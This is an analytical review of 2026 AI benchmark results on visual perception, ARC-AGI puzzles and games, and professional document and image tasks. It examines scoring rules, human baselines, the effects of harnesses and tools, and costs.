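3. **Visual grounding.** The image alone had to justify the answer, without outside knowledge or extra assumptions.
4. **Human solvability.** Three adults who hadn't seen any model's answer each had to answer correctly, with a limit of 60 seconds per question. They could zoom in but couldn't edit the image.
5. **Text-only filtering.** The researchers removed or rewrote questions if a reader could infer the answer without the image.

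Su and colleagues then removed questions that models already solved, which left 2,876. Of the eight models they tested, GPT-6 Astra did best at 65.6%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 63.9% and ByteDance's own Seed-Evolving at 58.4%. This selection shows how uneven the abilities of OpenAI's models were:

| Ability | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing grids | 81 | 54.3% | 92.6% |
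| Recognizing shapes | 247 | 61.9% | 89.9% |
| Tracing lines | 25 | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Reading charts | 475 | 55.8% | 78.7% |
| Perceiving colour | 156 | 37.2% | 65.4% |
| Recognizing characters | 484 | 19.6% | 53.9% |
| Counting | 131 | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| All questions | 2,876 | 37.2% | 65.6% |

The scoring rule flatters the models. Su and colleagues report pass@3, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of three attempts. If a model has a probability p of being right on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

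pass@3 = 1 − (1 − p)³

With a pass@3 score of 65.6%, Astra should have an accuracy between 30% and 65.6% on a single attempt. The lower figure assumes that every question is equally hard for the model, while the higher one assumes that it always gets the same questions right and always fails the rest, so extra attempts make no difference. For counting, the same calculation gives a range of 10% to 27.5%. A person who asks a model to count something will usually ask only once, so pass@3 makes the models look more useful than they are.

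Removing the solved questions has the opposite effect, lowering models' scores. If Su and colleagues had started with 10,000 valid questions and removed 7,124 that Astra would always get right, Astra would have scored about 90% on the original set, rather than the 65.6% it scored on the remaining questions. They don't report how many questions they removed or which models they used for the screening. The screening probably explains the low scores for recognizing characters. Models read the text in ordinary photographs about as well as people do, so the screening would have left mostly unusual or difficult text.

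The selection also favours people. There is no separate human score, and a fourth person might fail a question that three others answered correctly. One question is how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked one, and the answer is 106. Counting them in 60 seconds would leave less than 0.6 seconds per ring, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against questions that require extensive manual counting. The models still failed badly on it. Four of them gave answers from 16 to 171, and Astra gave 56, 78 and 121 in its three attempts.

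Counting is still the clearest weakness. No model scored above 27.5%, and in an earlier round of tests, all eight models failed the same 62% of counting questions in all three attempts. Models from different companies usually have different strengths, so failures this widespread suggest a common problem.

### What a scene implies

The answers in BabyVision and HumanSightBench are mostly visible in the picture. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) instead set out to test what people infer from a scene. Their questions include whether a car would fit between two parked ones, why someone in a video stopped running after a bus, and which customer at an ice-cream stand will be served next.

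The benchmark comes from the companies Scale AI and Elorian. It has 522 tasks, 288 with an image and 234 with a silent video. Half of the videos last longer than 76 seconds, and the longest lasts 28 minutes. Annotators wrote 3,466 candidate tasks, and reviewers rejected 85% of them over three rounds. They rejected a task if it needed specialist knowledge, if a sharp close-up would make the answer obvious, or if they disagreed about the answer.

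Models answer in their own words. Each task has a list of facts the answer must contain, usually just one, and Claude Opus 5 checks for them. An answer that misses any of them gets no credit. Guo and colleagues had models from OpenAI and Google regrade the answers of five models, and the ranking stayed the same.

Twenty people answered under the same conditions and scored 93.1%. They seem to have divided the tasks, with one answer per task, so the score is not an average of 20 complete tests. On the 63 tasks where they said they were unsure, they scored 85.7%.

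GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, the best of the 25 models in the paper. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* later listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%. Both models are far behind people, and the difference between them is not good evidence that Argon is better, because each score has a margin of about four points either way.

Without the images and videos, Astra scored 6.6%, mostly by guessing at questions with two possible answers, and got 4 of the 522 tasks right in all three attempts. Text-only shortcuts, a concern with MMMU, therefore explain very little of its score here.

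Models did worst on questions about social situations, averaging 24.4%, compared with 34.1% on the other tasks. Some of these questions have disputable answers. One asks who in a meeting is paying the least attention. The reference answer is a woman looking down, who could well be taking notes, while Astra chose a man looking at the camera. Guo and colleagues say that results on questions about people's thoughts and feelings should be read as agreement with the annotators, not as facts about the people in the pictures.

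Of the 25 models, 23 scored lower on videos than on images, and the average gap across all 25 was 7.3 points. Many models can't process video directly and get at most 500 still frames instead. For the 28-minute video, that means one frame every 3.4 seconds, so a short gesture could easily fall between two frames. But half of the videos are short enough that the limit doesn't affect them, and models had trouble with still images too.

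Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by main cause. They attributed 53% to errors in perception, such as misreading which way someone was facing, 41% to a failure to infer something not shown, and 5% to faulty reasoning from correct observations. This fits the results on exam questions, where reasoning helped models a lot but misreading images limited their scores.

The exact split is less reliable than it looks because Claude Opus 5 sorted the errors using only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. Without the picture, it couldn't check what the model had missed. The largest cause, at 21% of all errors, was missing the decisive cue. Guo and colleagues count this as a failure to infer what is not shown, but missing a cue is often just a failure to see it. Counting these as perception errors would raise perception's share to about 75%, though few errors came from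 reasoning under either classification.

### Where the lightbulb would land

A close look is sometimes not enough to solve these tasks. In one, a lightbulb hangs above a bald man with red glasses, and the question is where it would land relative to his body if it fell. It would land behind him, although the obvious answer is that it would hit him on the head.

A photograph doesn't record depth directly. In a simple camera, a point that is X metres to the side of the camera's line of sight, Y metres above it and Z metres away appears at this position in the picture:

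x = f × X / Z and y = f × Y / Z

Here f is a constant that depends on the lens. A bulb 0.2 metres to the side, 0.8 metres up and 2 metres away appears at x = 0.1f and y = 0.4f. A bulb 0.3 metres to the side, 1.2 metres up and 3 metres away appears at the same point in the image. If the man is standing 2 metres from the camera, the nearer bulb could hit him, but the farther one would land a metre behind him.

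The solver therefore needs another clue, and the lighting provides one:

1. A bulb above or in front of the man's face would light it and cast a shadow under his chin.
2. There is no such shadow, and only the top of his head shines.
3. The bulb must therefore be behind his head, and it would fall behind him.

Claude Opus 5 got this right in all three attempts when it just looked at the picture and answered. Guo and colleagues also ran it in a harness, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. This time the model enlarged parts of the picture, calculated the horizontal position of the bulb's centre and drew a vertical red line through it. The line crossed the man's head, so the model answered that the bulb would land on his head.

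The model had identified that a bulb half a metre behind the man would miss him, but it ruled out that position because it misinterpreted the lighting. It had precisely measured horizontal positions in the image (x), which cannot establish depth (Z).

### Tools, longer reasoning and newer models

Tools helped on average. Guo and colleagues tested four models on 388 of the tasks, using two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

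| Model and harness | Without tools | With tools | Median number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 30.8% | 51.3% | 72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 41.2% | 57.7% | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 28.4% | 35.8% | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 54.4% | 59.3% | 14 |

The Claude models made large gains, but each wrote more than 42,000 tokens of reasoning per task, about 32,000 words, to answer questions that people answer at a glance. The gains in Codex were much smaller, and no combination reached 60%.

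Tools were most useful when the evidence was in the picture but easy to miss. In one task, the model had to identify the winner of a rugby match from a 30-second video. Opus 5 first chose the team in red and black because it took a kneeling player in white as a sign that the white team had lost. With tools, it reviewed the seconds after the final whistle several times, saw players in white raising their arms, and answered correctly. Across the four models, errors from missed cues fell by 29% with tools. Errors like the one about the lightbulb, in which a model assumes that two things overlapping in a picture are lined up in space, fell only from 102 to 101.

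Longer reasoning helped less consistently. When the published results are weighted by the number of tasks, Astra gained about 11 points between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5.5 about 6, and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 3. More reasoning sometimes coincided with worse results. On tasks about what had happened before a picture was taken, Astra's score fell from 64% to 50% when its reasoning setting went up by one level. There are only 50 such tasks, so this is a difference of seven answers and could partly be chance.

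Newer models brought a much larger gain. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best pre-GPT-6 model in the comparison, scored 30.0%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. The gap between people and OpenAI's best model shrank from 63 points to just under 40 in one generation. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain, because Astra used fewer reasoning tokens per task than Sol (about 2,900 versus about 3,600). Contamination is also an unlikely explanation, since annotators wrote the questions specifically for this benchmark.

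OpenAI's models improved unevenly. GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2%, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Sol reached 46.6%. Anthropic's scores rose from 23.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 44.6% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Scores on HumanSightBench rose by a similar amount, from 37.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 65.6% for Astra. This is weaker evidence of progress than the rise on Guo and colleagues' benchmark, because Su and colleagues screened out some questions, while Guo and colleagues describe no such screening. If Su and colleagues used Sol or similar models to decide which questions to remove, they would have removed many that Sol could answer, lowering its score more than Astra's.

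These results are strong evidence that current methods can improve basic vision, but also that models don't yet see as well as people. An ordinary adult still gets nearly twice as many of these tasks right as the best model.

### Why models miss what people see

One explanation is that the encoder, which turns an image into tokens, discards details before the language model starts to answer. Tracking was the models' weakest ability in KidVis, and Wang and colleagues suggest that cutting an image into patches breaks up continuous lines and makes them hard to follow.

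Zooming in helps, which supports this explanation because an enlarged part of an image gets more tokens for the same content. A test in which Guo and colleagues varied the number of video frames also supports it. Astra scored 33.8% with at most 10 frames per video and 51.7% with up to 500, while the other three models gained between 6 and 9 points.

But lost detail can't explain every failure. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on one of BabyVision's line-tracing tasks, and Astra solved 84% of the line-tracing questions in HumanSightBench. If these models use patches, as most multimodal models do, then patches don't make it impossible to follow a line. Lost detail is also a poor explanation for the lightbulb task, since Opus 5 answered correctly from the original image and incorrectly after enlarging it.

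Chen and colleagues put more weight on language. They argue that models have a "verbalization bottleneck": they translate what they see into words before reasoning about it, which loses whatever is hard to describe, such as the exact curve of an edge. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a language model can typically use the image's embeddings at every step of its answer. But its written reasoning consists of words, and a phrase like "it curves down the left side" can fit several lines in a tangle equally well.

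Chen and colleagues' own training experiment offers some support. They used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 similar puzzles. Its score on BabyVision rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on tracking tasks did not improve. It went from 10.8% to 9.6%, a difference of about one question. Chen and colleagues think this is because tracking is the hardest of these skills to put into words, so more written reasoning doesn't help.

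If words were the main obstacle, models that answer by drawing should do better. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions so that image generators could mark the answer on the picture. The best generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right and failed every maze. This is weak evidence against the language explanation, because image generators are different models and drawing a route accurately is also difficult.

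Hou and colleagues also found that telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to think step by step barely changed its score on illusions and anomalies, which went from 55.0% to 54.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro already reasons before it answers, so the instruction may have added little. In their examples of the models' reasoning, a model often misperceived something at the start and used the rest of its answer to justify the mistake.

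Expectations learned in training may cause some of these first mistakes. In one HumanSightBench question, a speech bubble contains the meaningless word "cirto". Four models tried three times each, and all twelve answers were "grito", Spanish for "shout". In KidVis, models often answered that a five-legged cat had four legs. Either the models detected the letters and legs correctly but gave the expected answer anyway, or they detected them poorly and filled in the most likely answer. Giving the models an enlarged picture of the speech bubble would help distinguish these explanations. If they still answered "grito", poor resolution would be a much less likely cause.

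The third explanation is that the training data contains too few examples of these skills. People rarely write down what anyone can see. Someone captioning a picture of a pile of toy blocks is unlikely to mention how many are hidden at the back. Some results of the Qwen3-VL-8B experiment fit this explanation well. For example, the model's score at completing flat patterns rose from 23.3% to 45.0% after it was trained on only 1,400 puzzles. Model size seems to matter less. In the same family, a model with 235 billion parameters scored 22.2% on BabyVision, compared with 14.6% for one with 4 billion.

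The models also tend to fail in the same ways. When at least five models failed a task in Humanity's Sixth Sense, typically 80% of them did so for the same reason. That could be because companies train on similar data or because their models have similar designs. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra doesn't show which explanation is right, since OpenAI could have changed the data, the encoder or both.

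Su and colleagues point out that a low score only identifies a weakness, and that finding out whether more data would fix it requires a training experiment. Counting would be a good skill to test because software can generate any number of pictures with a known number of objects in them. If a model trained on millions of these pictures still counted badly in new photographs, a lack of training data would be a much less convincing explanation for the weakness.

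## The ARC-AGI puzzles

Tasks that people find easy don't always stay hard for AI. François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, introduced the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test how efficiently a person or machine learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. On the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, leading models scored under 1% in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September. Models usually receive these puzzles as text, so the jump is evidence that they got better at working out rules and planning, not at interpreting images.

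### Coloured grids

Each puzzle in the first two versions consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. Grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and the puzzles need only very basic ideas about objects and shapes. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old puzzles shouldn't help much.

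Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for years. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs the tests, gives the history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of a 2020 competition reached about 20% with a program that tried combinations of simple operations. In 2024 the best competition entry scored 53.5%, using models that trained further during the test. OpenAI's first reasoning models then made a breakthrough, and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5% in June 2026.

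ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules or steps. ARC Prize (2025) reported at the launch that language models without reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems below 10%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5%. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November, although one close observer had written, after a score of 85%, that no system would ever get above 95%.

### Games without instructions

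ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, and tried not to copy existing video games. They published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test AI companies' models.

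The score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people. If people need h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, then:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as people to finish a level scores 25% on it, and one that takes three times as many scores 11%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many. Later levels count for more, with level 6 worth six times as much as level 1, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

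Suppose a model completes the first four levels of a six-level game, using twice as many actions as people. Those levels carry 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 of the 21 points of weight, so the model scores 10/21 × 25%, or about 12%. A model that completes only the first level, as efficiently as people do, scores 1/21, or about 5%. Models that scored below 1% in March therefore rarely completed even the introductory levels efficiently.

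The squared term also makes progress look more sudden. A model that completes every level but takes three times as many actions as people scores 11%. If its successor completes them all with no more actions than people, the score jumps to 100%.

### Five months from the bottom to the top

The table shows the best-known results on the private games in 2026. The March score is from the launch paper, and the others are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

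| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

This was hard to predict from the scores of models released between Opus 4.6 and Sol. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A forecaster who drew a line through the scores up to that point would have expected almost no progress for years.

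ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

The best models from three companies have closed the gap, but many others still score low on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10% on ARC-AGI-3 in September.

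### What 100% means for people

ARC Prize gives people a score of 100% on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, but this isn't an average. On ARC-AGI-2, it means that at least two of the about nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved at least part of it. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates that an average of 4.8 people solved each puzzle in the set used to test models, which puts the average person at 53% or lower. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, about level with the average person in the study.

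Those people may have been able to do better. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each solved task, so they could earn more by skipping a hard puzzle and trying an easier one. Some puzzles may also have more than one defensible answer. The 98% listed for people on ARC-AGI-1 is instead the actual score of one person, who was probably far above average. Online workers averaged 64% on a public set of those puzzles.

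For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt, no instructions and a soft limit of 20 minutes. Participants received $115 to $140 per session and another $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people completed all its levels.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on these games under the official scoring rule.

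The baseline for the number of actions is harder to beat than that average suggests, because for each level it is the median among people who completed the level, which excludes anyone who got stuck earlier. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that it plays these games much better than an average adult seeing them for the first time.

Counting actions favours models in one way, because it leaves out the thinking between them. A model can write thousands of words of reasoning before acting. A person with 20 minutes per game and no reward for saving moves has good reason to press a few keys and see what happens. People would probably use fewer moves if they were penalised for each one.

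ARC Prize also changed the baseline, which was originally the second-best player on each level. It found that its scoring changes raised scores by only about half a point, but most models scored near zero at the time, so the changes could have a larger effect on a model that finishes every level. Even so, Astra needed only about half as many actions as the median player.

People are still cheaper than Astra. Astra's run on the 55 private games cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. A human attempt cost about $13 before bonuses. If people finish 42% of their attempts, a finished game costs about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost per game.

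### Memory between moves

The score of 99.9% also depends on the harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. That is room for at most 42 frames of 4,096 cells each, and people needed about 50 actions for one level of one game.

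OpenAI changed two settings. The model kept its reasoning from one action to the next, and when the conversation grew too long, it summarized the older parts instead of losing them. ARC Prize later added a similar option of its own, the Provider Adapter, and tested Astra both ways:

| Model | Games | Standard harness | With better memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
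| GPT-5.6 Sol | Private | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The jump from 7.8% to 99.9% came more from the better model than from better memory, though memory also contributed a good deal. In the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points more than Sol.

Astra scored well without long reasoning once its memory worked. With its reasoning setting at "none", it scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. There was presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the gain probably came more from keeping a usable record of the game than from preserving reasoning.

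These settings seem fair, since people don't forget their plans after every move. Chollet took a similar view, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software built for the benchmark. He thinks differences between companies' settings are tolerable if ARC Prize reports them clearly. But these differences make some comparisons unreliable. Opus 5's score in July was nearly four times Sol's, but part of that lead may have come from a harness that suited Sol badly.

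Tools also raise scores. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% on the 25 public games when it could search a log of past moves and run its own scripts. It wrote 734 of them. This is weaker evidence than Astra's result, because the public games have been available to everyone since March and the human testers had no such tools.

ARC Prize found that a harness can generalize badly. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with three public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a further game the model scored 0% with or without it.

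### Training on the format

Astra had not seen the private games, but OpenAI may have trained it on similar ones. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles and then train it on them with reinforcement learning. After millions of puzzles, very little in a new test would be unfamiliar.

ARC Prize believes that this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. Its test prompts represent the grids as numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or of which colour each number stands for. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC-AGI colour code in its reasoning, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The model had clearly learned the format in training, but this doesn't show how much that knowledge raised its score.

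For ARC-AGI-3, the best evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Fable 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

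Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on such data, but Witness can't show whether the company did.

ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning. During the games, the model translated what it saw into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before. Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and its planned moves. Such notes are good evidence that a model is reasoning about the game in front of it, but they don't rule out special training, since a company could train a model to take them.

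Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did improve across Witness as a whole, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. The two positions are quite close. Opus 5 probably reasons better in general, but by less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggests.

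The Witness comparison came before Astra, whose gains seem broader. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Humanity's Sixth Sense, whose everyday scenes have little in common with grid games, so training on ARC-style games probably doesn't explain that result. However, ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real work lacks.

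### Text, not pictures

People play ARC-AGI-3 by looking at a coloured screen, but OpenAI notes that models in the official tests receive only a text version of the frame and their current level number after each action. They also reply in text. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, a model clicks on a cell by giving two coordinates from 0 to 63. ARC Prize tests models that can't process images, and Opus 5 finished the public games for Strands Agents without screenshots.

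A person who sees the grid as an image notices at once that some cells form an L-shape, but has to count to find that its corner is in column 37. A model that reads the grid as text gets every cell's colour and position exactly, but has to work out the shapes from them.

*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that models scored lower on the older puzzles when images replaced the text. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, models often confused a cell with its neighbours, and a frame in ARC-AGI-3 has ten times as many cells. Images did help when the researchers combined them with text, so that the model could use the picture for the overall pattern and the text for exact positions. Current models would probably lose less by switching to pictures than the models in the study did.

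ARC-AGI-3 therefore supports the claim that AI will surpass people at processing text, but only for exact descriptions of a small artificial world. It is not evidence that models see as well as people. Astra can finish nearly all of these games but fails almost half of the tasks in Humanity's Sixth Sense, where it must first get the facts from a picture or video.

Models can play some games by sight. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed from images alone, and that it beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. But walkthroughs of FireRed have been available for two decades, and Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel, so both are more familiar than an ARC-AGI-3 game. A fairer test of vision would give models and people the same ARC-AGI-3 screens as images and count the actions each needs.

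## Professional work with documents and images

The best models answer exam questions about diagrams and scientific charts about as well as good students do. Professional work requires more, such as checking an engineering drawing against a written specification, or finding the one band that matters in a biology image and explaining what it means. Several tests from 2026 measure this kind of work, and the best models still make many mistakes on all of them. Most of these tests have no human score, so they can't show whether AI surpasses people. The clearest exception is a medical study in which an AI system easily beat general doctors, but reading images seems to have played little or no part in that result.

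### Drawings, schematics and scans

The broadest of these tests is Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) test, released in November. It has 200 private tasks from ten industries. The model works from files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans, and has to produce something a client or colleague could use, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a marked-up image. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) explains that models can run code, search the web and view images for up to 250 turns, and that they can't complete the tasks without the visual files.

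Each task has about 70 criteria, some with more weight than others. "Regression" criteria are basic checks that any good model should pass, and "Climb" criteria are harder. The main score counts only the harder ones:

score = weight of the Climb criteria met / weight of all Climb criteria

Suppose a task about a floor plan has three Climb criteria: the correct floor area (weight 5), a complete list of fire exits (weight 3) and readable labels (weight 2). A model that misses a fire exit but gets the rest right scores 70%. An architect would still have to correct the list before using it.

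Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 57%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 53%. Fable 5.2 could have completed far fewer than 57% of the tasks without any mistakes, but it probably met more than 57% of all the criteria, because the score leaves out the easy ones.

Artificial Analysis reports no human score, so nobody knows how many criteria a professional would miss. Someone given the same files without the list of criteria would probably miss some too. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, grades the work and could overlook a mistake in a drawing that it can't read well.

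Word documents and text files were the hardest types of output, and no model scored above 52% on either, so difficulty producing images can't be the main reason for the low scores. Models may have misread the source files or left out something a client would expect in a report.

The work is cheap by professional standards. Fable 5.2 cost about $32 per task, Carbon about $6 and GPT-6.1 Sol about $1. Sol's score was within ten points of the best. Few engineers would mark up a set of drawings for $32. The total cost is higher because someone has to find the mistakes, which may mean going through the drawings again.

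### Images from the laboratory

*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 161 questions about laboratory images, which 31 scientists wrote based on their own work. The images include photographs of cells, maps of DNA molecules, and gels, in which proteins separate into bands or spots by size. The answers are short, and the questions are not multiple choice.

The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 26.5% when they simply looked at the image and answered. For each model, 83% to 93% of the failures came from misreading or misinterpreting the image, and few came from arithmetic errors or applying the wrong scientific principle. Sol, for example, counted five cells in a picture with six. Another model, asked which features on a DNA map were at least 600 units long, relied on the typical length of one feature instead of measuring the map.

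The models were also overconfident. At most 30% of the answers that a model gave with high confidence were correct.

Tools helped a great deal. Lau and colleagues let the models write code to crop, enlarge and measure the images:

| Model and harness | Without tools | With tools | Increase in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 26.5% | 49.1% | 40-fold |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in OpenCode | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432-fold |
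| Kimi K3 in OpenCode | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28-fold |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139-fold |

These gains suggest that the models already had much of the scientific knowledge they needed but couldn't make out the details at first glance.

Lau and colleagues say the questions are straightforward for scientists in the right field, who can answer them by looking. That is plausible for most of the questions, but the study has no human score to confirm it. Other experts did answer each question independently, taking 16 minutes on average, including the time to write out their reasons. The researchers kept a question only if these answers matched the original answer or the experts later reached a consensus. A scientist seeing the final set for the first time would therefore score well, but probably below 100%.

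People can't always judge an image by eye either. One question asks for a ranking of protein levels, and two of the bands differ in darkness by only 5% when measured with software. Four of the ten models ranked the two as equal, and many scientists would probably do the same without the software.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reported results for newer models using tools on the same 161 questions. Each model tried every question three times and got credit only if all three answers were correct. Gemini 4 Carbon got credit for 103 questions (64%) and GPT-6 Astra for 101 (63%).

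This rule is much stricter than taking an average. Astra solved about three quarters of the questions at least once, so it was right in only one or two of its three attempts on about 12% of them. Its average accuracy was therefore between 67% and 71%, only slightly above the 65.8% that Opus 5 reached in the original study. Kimi K3.1 Pro also solved about three quarters of the questions at least once but got only 45% right every time. A scientist who asks Kimi a question once can't easily tell whether it is one that Kimi consistently gets right.

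Although having tools helped, using them more didn't reliably help further. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol, yet they scored 60% and 59%. In one question, the models had to estimate a protein's mass from the height of a faint spot in a gel:

- Astra enlarged the image once, looked at it and correctly answered 40 to 50 kilodaltons, a unit of molecular mass. This took six turns.
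- Sonnet 5.5 measured pixels, drew reference lines and calculated a mass of about 48.7 kilodaltons. It gave the same answer after 18 turns.
- Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed images 20 times, but answered 50 to 70. It had apparently gone by the printed number next to the spot and the arrow pointing to it.

Grok's mistake resembles the one Opus 5 made about the falling lightbulb, when it carefully measured the wrong thing and so gave a wrong answer. The similar scores of Sonnet and Sol show that a long record of checks is a poor reason to trust an answer. They don't show that Sonnet would do as well with fewer checks, because the two are different models.

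For some laboratories, price may matter more than the last few points of accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.06 per question. A scientist paid $60 an hour would cost $16 for 16 minutes, over 250 times as much. Drug researchers sometimes have images from hundreds of thousands of experiments, and paying a scientist to spend that long on each would cost millions of dollars.

### Finding a button and finishing the job

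To use ordinary office software, a model has to find the right items on the screen and carry out a long series of steps. OpenAI reports results on benchmarks for both skills. In ScreenSpot-Pro, the model sees a screenshot of professional software and has to locate the item an instruction refers to. In OSWorld 2.0, it works on whole tasks on a computer and gets partial credit for unfinished work.

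| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro, without tools | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Estimated time per OSWorld task | about 75 minutes | about 40 minutes |

Astra failed to locate 7.3% of the items, compared with 23.1% for Sol, a reduction of about two thirds. On OSWorld 2.0, the share of credit the model missed fell by only a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%. Trouble finding things on the screen is therefore unlikely to be the main reason models fail at longer tasks. These tasks also require models to plan, keep track of what they have done and detect when a step has gone wrong.

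The 72.6% score also overstates how often Astra finishes a job without mistakes. If it fills in nine of a form's ten fields correctly, it may earn most of the credit, but the user still has a form with a mistake in it.

OpenAI gives no human score for either test. Even comparisons between models can be misleading here. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists Fable 5.1 at 72.9% on OSWorld 2.0, just ahead of Astra, but according to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for its own report on Fable 5.1, so the two figures aren't comparable.

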